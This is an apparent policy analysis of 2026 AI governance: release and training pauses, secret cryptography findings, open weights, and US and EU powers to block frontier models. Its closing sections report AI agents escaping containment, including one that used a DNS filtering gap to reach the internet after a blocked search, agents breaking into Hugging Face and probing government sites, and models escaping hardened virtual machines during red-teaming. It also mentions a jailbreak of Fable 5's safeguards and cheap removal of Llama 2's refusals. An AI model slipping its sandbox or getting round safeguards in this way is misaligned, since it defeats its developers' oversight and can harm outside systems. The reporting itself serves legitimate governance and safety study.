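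Some coverage confused this pause with a separate decision to delay training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model as a pause in its release. The training delay gives Anthropic time to improve security and alignment, while the release pause gives it time to improve its defences against misuse. Existing models remain available, which *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) confirms for the training delay.

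Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic is keeping to the release pause, but the training delay is harder to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages of training as part of its normal cycle.

It is harder to judge when the release pause should end. The reports describe the condition as "better classifiers", which could mean almost any improvement, and Anthropic would decide when they were good enough. A stronger condition would set a maximum rate of successful attacks and require outside testers to measure it. In the example above, cutting the share of harmful attempts that get through from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would reduce the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. The condition should also limit false alarms, because a classifier that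 blocked every request would meet the limit on successful attacks.

The pause seems to allow the kind of vetted access Anthropic offers to Mythos, since the reports describe only general or widespread release as paused. Anthropic's staff can also use new models, though the company requires them to wait 14 days before using the models for capabilities research.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

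Cryptography protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so programmers can't fix them like ordinary software bugs. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

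The developers decided to look for the weaknesses, report them to the US government first, and keep their methods secret. They consulted officials about "what to disclose and when". VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks began in the summer and that Google also reported progress, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. They told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. The NSA then issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected.

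The companies argued that testing shows them what a model can do before release, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They restricted access to the findings and withheld the exact discovery dates. They are also adding safeguards to stop their internal and commercial models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei.

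Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to halt it and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration requested a pause, but couldn't establish whether every company complied. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA pushed back on the reports on December 8 and said it wasn't slowing AI. In their statement, the companies didn't mention a request, but they argued against slowing legitimate research because adversaries could make the same discoveries.

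VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, the United States already has a form of deployment permission, but the public can't examine its criteria or refusals.

Outsiders could check very little about the weaknesses. Neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or explained whether the findings weakened them or broke them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, but the agency had relied on a briefing from the United States.

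Official warnings added to the confusion. On December 2 the NSA described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint notice, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

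The two warnings may be compatible, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca is that information is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long it must stay secret, *y* is how long the switch to safe cryptography will take, and *z* is the time until an attack works. If a secret must last ten years, the switch takes six months and an attack arrives in five years, the secret is already in danger although nobody can read it today. Withholding a method may lengthen *z*, and switching faster shortens *y*. Neither the companies nor the government can recover messages that an attacker has already recorded.

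Anthropic had published a different cryptographic finding that same week, a theoretical attack on some post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers were able to study the attack and concluded that it wasn't practical. They couldn't study the secret findings, and speculation about those spread while the price of bitcoin plunged.

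The companies could let outsiders check some of their claims without publishing the methods. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a dated document, which would later prove that they hadn't altered it. They could also show that an attack worked by solving a challenge set by independent cryptographers, but this would reveal which algorithm was vulnerable and might help others find the method. Giving a few independent cryptographers confidential access would be safer, as long as they were free to disagree publicly about the severity.

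### The gap between internal and public models

The internal–public gap is the difference between what a developer's own staff can use and what everyone else can. Both cryptographic findings came from unreleased models, which shows how much the gap can matter. The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. A company with a large enough lead in hacking, persuasion or research could gain power over rivals, customers and even governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers an extreme case, in which a small group uses its exclusive access to advanced AI to seize power.

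Wider access reduces that concentration of power but also helps attackers. A company could instead tell the public what its internal models can do without releasing them. In cryptography, for example, most defenders need to know which systems to replace, but don't need a model that can devise the attack. Amodei's proposed law would partly provide this kind of information by requiring developers to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. This would make it harder for a company to build up a large lead in secret, but wouldn't eliminate the lead.

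A waiting period on research use can reverse the gap, creating what the AI Futures Project calls a "negative internal-public gap", but only if it outlasts the delay before release. Suppose a developer would normally release a model 60 days after training ends:

| Rule | Research use starts | General release | Public access compared with research use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period | Day 0 | Day 60 | 60 days later |
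| 14-day waiting period | Day 14 | Day 60 | 46 days later |
| 90-day waiting period | Day 90 | Day 60 | 30 days earlier |
| Release held for 180 days | Day 0 | Day 180 | 180 days later |
| 90-day waiting period and release held for 180 days | Day 90 | Day 180 | 90 days later |

A short waiting period for researchers leaves the developer ahead of the public, and a long pause on public release can cancel the effect of a longer waiting period. If misuse safeguards delay release by six months, a regulator that wants the public to have the model first must make the researchers wait more than six months.

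Reversing the gap would let rivals query and distil the public model before its developer's researchers were allowed to use it, and a foreign company outside the rule could use it for AI research immediately. The AI Futures Project accepts that spending longer at lower levels of capability may have an advantage when protection against theft and distillation is weak. A rule that covered only research would also still let a company use the model before release to find weaknesses in other people's systems or plan its commercial strategy.

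Giving universities, public bodies and security organisations early access to the model would spread some of the power without a general release. This would work best if the company didn't choose all the recipients, since it could otherwise reward allies and exclude critics.

### Open weights and irreversibility

Publishing a model's weights (open-weight release) permanently removes the gap for that model. No company or government can later take it away from users it dislikes. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can study its activations and retrain it without asking permission, which is especially valuable because companies give even official evaluators so little white-box access.

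Supporters also argue that the risk is smaller than it looks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. It found too little evidence to estimate this risk for most kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended in 2024 that the government monitor open models for danger but not yet restrict them. Both judgements concerned much weaker models than those of late 2026.

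The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that it can't be undone. A developer's filters run on its own servers, so they don't come with the weights. Users can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. *BadLlama* (2023) describes doing this to the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without damaging its general abilities. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that some models would soon be too risky to publish, at least at first.

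Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous ability three months after releasing a model, and defenders need two years to protect themselves. The developer can withdraw the model after three months if it runs only as a service, but if the weights are public, attackers can use them for the full two years. A marginal-risk estimate made on release day may also be too low, because people keep improving a published model with further training and better tools. By then the developer can't withdraw the weights in response to a revised estimate.

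This objection is strongest for the first model with a dangerous ability and much weaker for later ones. A reasonable rule would let developers publish weights when a model is no more dangerous than those already openly available, or when defenders have had time to prepare. A real drawback is that independent researchers would always be studying somewhat older models. The rule would also protect much less once a developer elsewhere published an equally capable model. If Chinese developers did so as soon as they caught up, holding back the weights would usually give defenders no more than 6 to 12 extra months, based on Amodei's estimate of the American lead.

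## The legal power to block a development step

A government needs legal authority to stop a developer that disagrees with it. That authority has six parts: who can block a step, which steps they can block, who has to prove what, what happens if nobody decides in time, where the developer can appeal, and what the penalty is for disobeying. A weakness in one part can make the others ineffective. For example, an agency that may halt any training run has little power if the fine for ignoring it is no more than the company's revenue for an hour.

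### What happens if the regulator stays silent

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA objects, so it doesn't need explicit approval. By contrast, an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it, however long that takes.

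The FDA applies the stricter default to the same drug later, when the company needs approval to sell it. This resembles the split between discovering a capability and getting permission to deploy it. A trial exposes a few people under supervision to learn what the drug does, while a sale could expose anyone. A similar AI law would let developers start testing after a short notice period, but would require explicit approval before staff or customers use the model for work. The comparison is weaker where a test can do damage outside the laboratory, as OpenAI's did in July.

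The default matters most when the regulator is short of staff. Suppose developers submit ten models a year and the agency can review only six. A rule that allows release unless the agency objects would let four models a year out unreviewed, while a rule that requires the agency's approval would add four models a year to the backlog and put the agency under heavy pressure to approve them quickly. Certification is also unreliable if the checking is poor. The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft.

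OpenAI's proposal of June 2, 2026 has the same default as drug trials but gives the reviewing agency no power to object. Khan (2026) goes through the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but not block anything. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and would remain liable for severe harm.

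Khan objects that such a rule constrains developers least when CAISI is busiest, and that neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. Khan would prefer that a late evaluation trigger a limited extension. An extension would help with an occasional overrun but not with a permanent shortage of reviewers. It also wouldn't help if CAISI finished on time and advised against release, since the developer could release anyway. Khan grants that keeping a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers is a legitimate aim.

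### Who has to prove what

The wording of a legal test can matter as much as which side bears the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence indicates a 5 per cent chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. If the regulator has to prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not, it loses and the developer can release the model. If the developer has to prove that the chance is below 1 per cent, the developer loses. But if the regulator has to prove only that a material risk exists, 5 per cent may well be enough.

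Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's proposal. It covers developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer did not complete and publish the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
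- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Only the last of the four violations involves a finding of danger. A developer therefore could not protect itself by giving its evaluator too little time to find a danger, which is probably the best feature of the framework.

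The framework also includes optional safeguards against abuse that lawmakers could adopt. One would require the agency to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders available in urgent cases. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The evaluator's conclusion would then be decisive, so the agency could do very little if the evaluator were qualified but lenient.

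The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, is much narrower. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

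Commerce would find it hard to get a court to block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Commerce would need to build a detailed case separate from the evaluator's, and that the court would owe no deference to either of them. Courts normally accept an agency's technical findings if reasonable evidence supports them. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would presumably consider that harm when deciding whether the risk was real, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

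Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft represents the June framework. The draft is hard to reconcile with that framework, under which a missing or rushed evaluation could be enough to stop further deployments. The draft would also let evaluators certify themselves, though Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will revise the draft.

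### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill lets the government act first and defend its decision afterwards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how an emergency order would work:

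1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The thresholds for harm are the same 50 people or $1 billion.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
3. A provisional order suspends or restricts the model's development, internal use or deployment for up to 45 days.
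4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
5. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.

The two orders together could stop work for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress receives a copy. Because the Secretary bears the burden of proof, the government needs evidence held by the developer. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who can see unredacted records and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

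The power covers every stage of a model's life but only a few kinds of danger. The definition of catastrophic risk in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists help with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed without human oversight, and models that evade control. It omits automated AI research. A developer whose models were taking over the design of their successors might not present an "imminent" risk until very late in that process. The bill fits sudden dangers better. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did far less than $1 billion in damage, but their escape would probably have counted as a loss of control, which the developer would have had to report to the government within 72 hours.

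The bill would also weaken as training methods improved, because the official in charge could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it.

Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have filed a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles the aviation default, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day.

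The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and their leaders have called for AI legislation, though the White House may resist it (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

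### Other proposals and existing powers

In its August blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government go to court to halt development, internal deployment or outside use as a last resort, if disclosure and standards have failed (ARI, 2026).

In November, Amodei named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The last two go further than the June framework or the October draft, because they would restrict a developer before any particular model had shown an imminent danger. Amodei calls the list an early outline.

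Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment from the same summer, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but not these powers. The powers apply to models on the EU market, so a developer could generally train a model and use it for its own research in the United States without being subject to them.

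The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives nobody a veto over AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on September 29. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promise would be embarrassed and might displease the government.

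| Proposal or law | Who can block | Which steps | What they must show | If nobody acts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June proposal | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Release goes ahead | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Deployment | One of four violations | Deployment goes ahead | Fast-track court challenge |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Release and use | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Release goes ahead | A court decides from the start |
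| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Development, internal use, deployment | Imminent catastrophic risk | Work goes ahead, and existing orders expire | Hearing, then federal courts |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Availability in the EU | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | The model stays available | EU courts |
| White House accord | Nobody | None | Not applicable | Work goes ahead | Not applicable |

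In every row of the table, the developer may proceed if the regulator says nothing. Khan compares Anthropic's framework to aviation testing, and the comparison is fair for the framework's evaluations, but a developer wouldn't need a certificate before deploying a model. Lawmakers who want the regulator's approval to come first will have to write a bill that prohibits deployment without it.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

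On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The agencies were then to design a framework that let developers ask whether an unreleased model met the threshold. A developer could voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order's clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

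Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, about a week later. Within days, the government discovered that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

The government used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that it had previously used them mostly for chips and computing hardware, and never to restrict access to frontier models. Anthropic couldn't limit Fable 5 to US citizens with the access controls it had, so it switched off both models worldwide. On June 26 the government allowed a small group of vetted users to access Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1.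 Anthropic chose to cooperate and did not challenge the order in court.

On June 26, before the first case was over, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI objected to this process becoming the long-term default but considered it the quickest route to wider access, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). This answered Lee's (2026) question, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, about whether the government was singling Anthropic out or adopting a policy for the whole industry.

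In October, the legal publication Lawfare similarly called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted from the start that the voluntary order would work as compulsory preapproval. The term "licensing" isn't exact, since this system lacked the application form, published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing system normally has. But a developer that has just watched a competitor lose its best products will probably treat a government request as an order.

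### Speed, secrecy and retaliation

The June case counters the objection that officials would be too slow to use a government veto. They acted within days of finding the jailbreak, and the controls lasted 18 days. However, they acted after release, when anyone with an account could already have misused the model. The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It covered foreigners, including doctors and security staff in allied countries, but an American criminal could have kept using the model if Anthropic had been able to check citizenship.

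A statute could allow the same speed with more openness, since the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could also take effect almost at once. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). According to The Information, it was still refusing to release information about the framework in November. Developers can't design models to meet criteria they don't know, and ARI describes the government as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

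The secrecy makes abuse hard to rule out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and mentions the suspicion that the withdrawal was revenge. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over the company's limits on military use of Claude. The later restriction of GPT-5.6 is some evidence against revenge, because OpenAI was not in the same dispute, but officials could have had both a real security worry and a grudge.

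The episode also shows that a right of appeal may offer little protection. A company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill for the next release has good reason not to sue, even if it would win. Hashim thinks the October draft reads like a company's attempt to protect itself after such treatment. The FRONTIER Act would address the problem more directly by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as espionage, so the clause would reduce the opportunity for abuse but not eliminate it.

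### What disobedience costs

The FRONTIER Act sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its transparency and verification rules. Over 60 days, a developer could be fined up to $60 million for each violation, which is less than 6 per cent of its research budget if it spends more than $1 billion a year on research. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day, or $600 million over 60 days.

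A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose the $50 billion company would gain $1 billion by deploying a model 60 days early and has a 50% chance of getting caught.

| Penalty | Fine for 60 days | Expected fine | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $60 million | $30 million | No |
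| $10 million a day | $600 million | $300 million | No |
| 3 per cent of annual revenue, once | $1.5 billion | $750 million | No |
| 0.1 per cent of annual revenue a day | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |

Fines based on revenue rise as a company grows. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes tying fines to global annual revenue and raising them for repeated violations. Such fines work badly against a well-funded startup that hasn't sold anything yet, so the EU's rule and SB 27 charge a fixed sum or a percentage of revenue, whichever is greater. Better detection can also make a smaller fine sufficient. If the chance of getting caught rose from one-half to nine-tenths, the 3 per cent fine would be enough.

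An injunction is a court order to stop. A company that ignores one is in contempt of court. The judge can keep raising the fines until it obeys, or jail the people responsible, so the company can't simply treat the penalty as a business expense. But an injunction has to arrive in time. It can stop a training run halfway through or keep an unreleased model inside the company, but it can't recall published weights or erase what researchers have already learned from a model.

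Personal liability penalizes the people who make the decision. The FRONTIER Act would make wilful violations of an emergency order a crime, and a chief executive sentenced to prison couldn't pass that penalty on to shareholders. Anthropic's framework would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework and to certify every year that it had complied. American executives who knowingly certify false financial reports have faced prison since 2002.

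It is hard to prove that an executive acted wilfully when staff several levels below made the decision, as seems to have happened in June when OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. Harsh personal penalties could also lead executives to avoid learning about problems, or discourage capable people from taking the safety job. Such penalties seem better suited to clear acts, such as lying to an evaluator or ignoring an order, than to honest mistakes about what a model can do.

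### Challenges in US courts

A developer would probably argue first that Congress never gave the government the power it is using. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the June order mandatory without a statute authorizing it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Informal pressure is harder to challenge, because the government can say that the developer agreed.

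Older statutes give weak support for anything broader. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog discusses two that a president might try. One is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The other is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct materials towards national defence. Nobody has used either to slow a technology. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect clear permission from Congress before the executive exercises a power of great economic importance, and rationing compute across the AI industry would surely be such a power.

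Export control gives the government a stronger legal basis. The main statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on public consultation and judicial review, although a company can still raise constitutional claims. That may help explain why the government chose export control and why Anthropic didn't sue.

A new statute would solve the problem of authority but leave other legal problems. Since 2024, judges have not had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, so they would decide for themselves what "imminent" or "material risk" means. An agency also has to give reasons that fit its evidence, and it could lose in court if it treated two similar models differently without explaining why. The Supreme Court has also limited agencies' power to impose fines in their own tribunals. The FRONTIER Act's transparency and verification fines avoid that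 limit because the Attorney General would have to seek them in court.

The constitutional objections depend on which step the government blocks. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material. An order against publishing a research paper would directly face this First Amendment obstacle, and an order against publishing model weights might too, since courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. A ban on running a model to design its successor looks much more like ordinary regulation of conduct. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output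 was speech.

A developer could also argue that a pause takes its property without compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a 45- or 90-day order would probably survive unless the government kept renewing it. Due process usually requires a hearing before the government acts, but in an emergency courts allow a prompt hearing afterwards. The FRONTIER Act follows that pattern. A permanent ban with no way to earn permission would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a pause with stated conditions for lifting it.

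### Federal override of state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. Developers dislike having to follow several sets of rules, so they often support a federal bill only if it overrides state laws. The FRONTIER Act is narrower than its sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, which proposed suspending state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reports, but it would not affect state laws on matters such as protecting children.

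Under that wording, SB 27's research cap and waiting period might survive because they are neither reports nor audits, but its reporting duties probably wouldn't. Courts would have to decide. Anthropic's October draft would go further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. According to Hashim, Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

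Even if no federal law overrides California's, a developer could argue that one state may not regulate research that affects the whole country. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised mostly in other states. California could also limit its law to work done within the state, but companies might then move the research elsewhere.

Khan mainly worries that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal system works, developers could spend months or years under neither. The FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier gets its licence to hire one. These steps could easily take 18 months, while California's safety law is already in force. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only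 when the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

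## Pauses that companies imposed on themselves, and how a pause ends

In 2026 OpenAI halted some of its training twice and Anthropic postponed a training run. No law required them to, and nobody outside either company had to approve the restart.

| | OpenAI's first pause | OpenAI's second pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, then signs of Critical cyber ability in Astra | An agent reached the internet | No incident |
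| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| What continued | Smaller runs, other research, products | ChatGPT and the service for developers | Sale of existing models |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | September 20 to October 1 | At least six weeks, into January |
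| Condition for restart | Each job meets new security rules | Gap closed and more attack tests done | Six weeks, then Anthropic's judgement |
| Outside approval | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

### OpenAI's first pause

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided about each kind of job separately, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold after that, while researchers used smaller runs to test the new safeguards. Other research and product work continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for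 two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause, the break-in and the evidence about Astra, but the dates suggest that only the break-in triggered it. The pause began in late July, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI concluded only on August 6 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence about Astra does help explain why some work stayed halted for longer. OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra jobs stopped until it had moved them to better-protected systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

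OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, after the two weeks were over. Even so, its alignment lead, Mia Glaese, said "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to the news site Forkast.

### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It tried to reach a real search engine and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system (DNS), which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used that gap to send questions to a public chatbot.

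OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the training run continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. According to the company's explanation, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the attempt, but the assumption about internet access was wrong. OpenAI made restarting conditional on confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own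 system to find weaknesses).

The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports that OpenAI will start a new run with more alignment training instead of resuming the affected one, because the model had tried to escape even though the old run already penalised such behaviour.

Kahn takes the escape as a sign that the August security measures were insufficient. Kahn is right about containment, but the monitoring OpenAI expanded in August worked, and this agent did far less harm than those in July. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence of a possible OpenAI agent trying to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, a claim to which OpenAI had not responded. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

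### Anthropic's delay

In August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it had found three cases in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests run with partners. 北京商报 reported in September that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and pausing non-essential training and the setup of some reinforcement learning environments.

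Anthropic later put off its next pretraining run from November until at least January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve its alignment work, and would wait longer if necessary. No security incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

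Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, which is some evidence that it will accept a commercial cost for safety. But outsiders can't easily tell how large the cost was, because they don't know when the run would otherwise have started or whether Anthropic had everything else ready. It is also harder to find a principled reason to end a precautionary delay, because Anthropic has no single fault to repair, whereas OpenAI could check whether it had closed a particular gap.

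### What OpenAI changed

Before restarting on October 1, OpenAI blocked the DNS route in two independent layers. On October 23 it published a fuller account of its new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In November it described its safeguards for all stages of a model's life.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. They have found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

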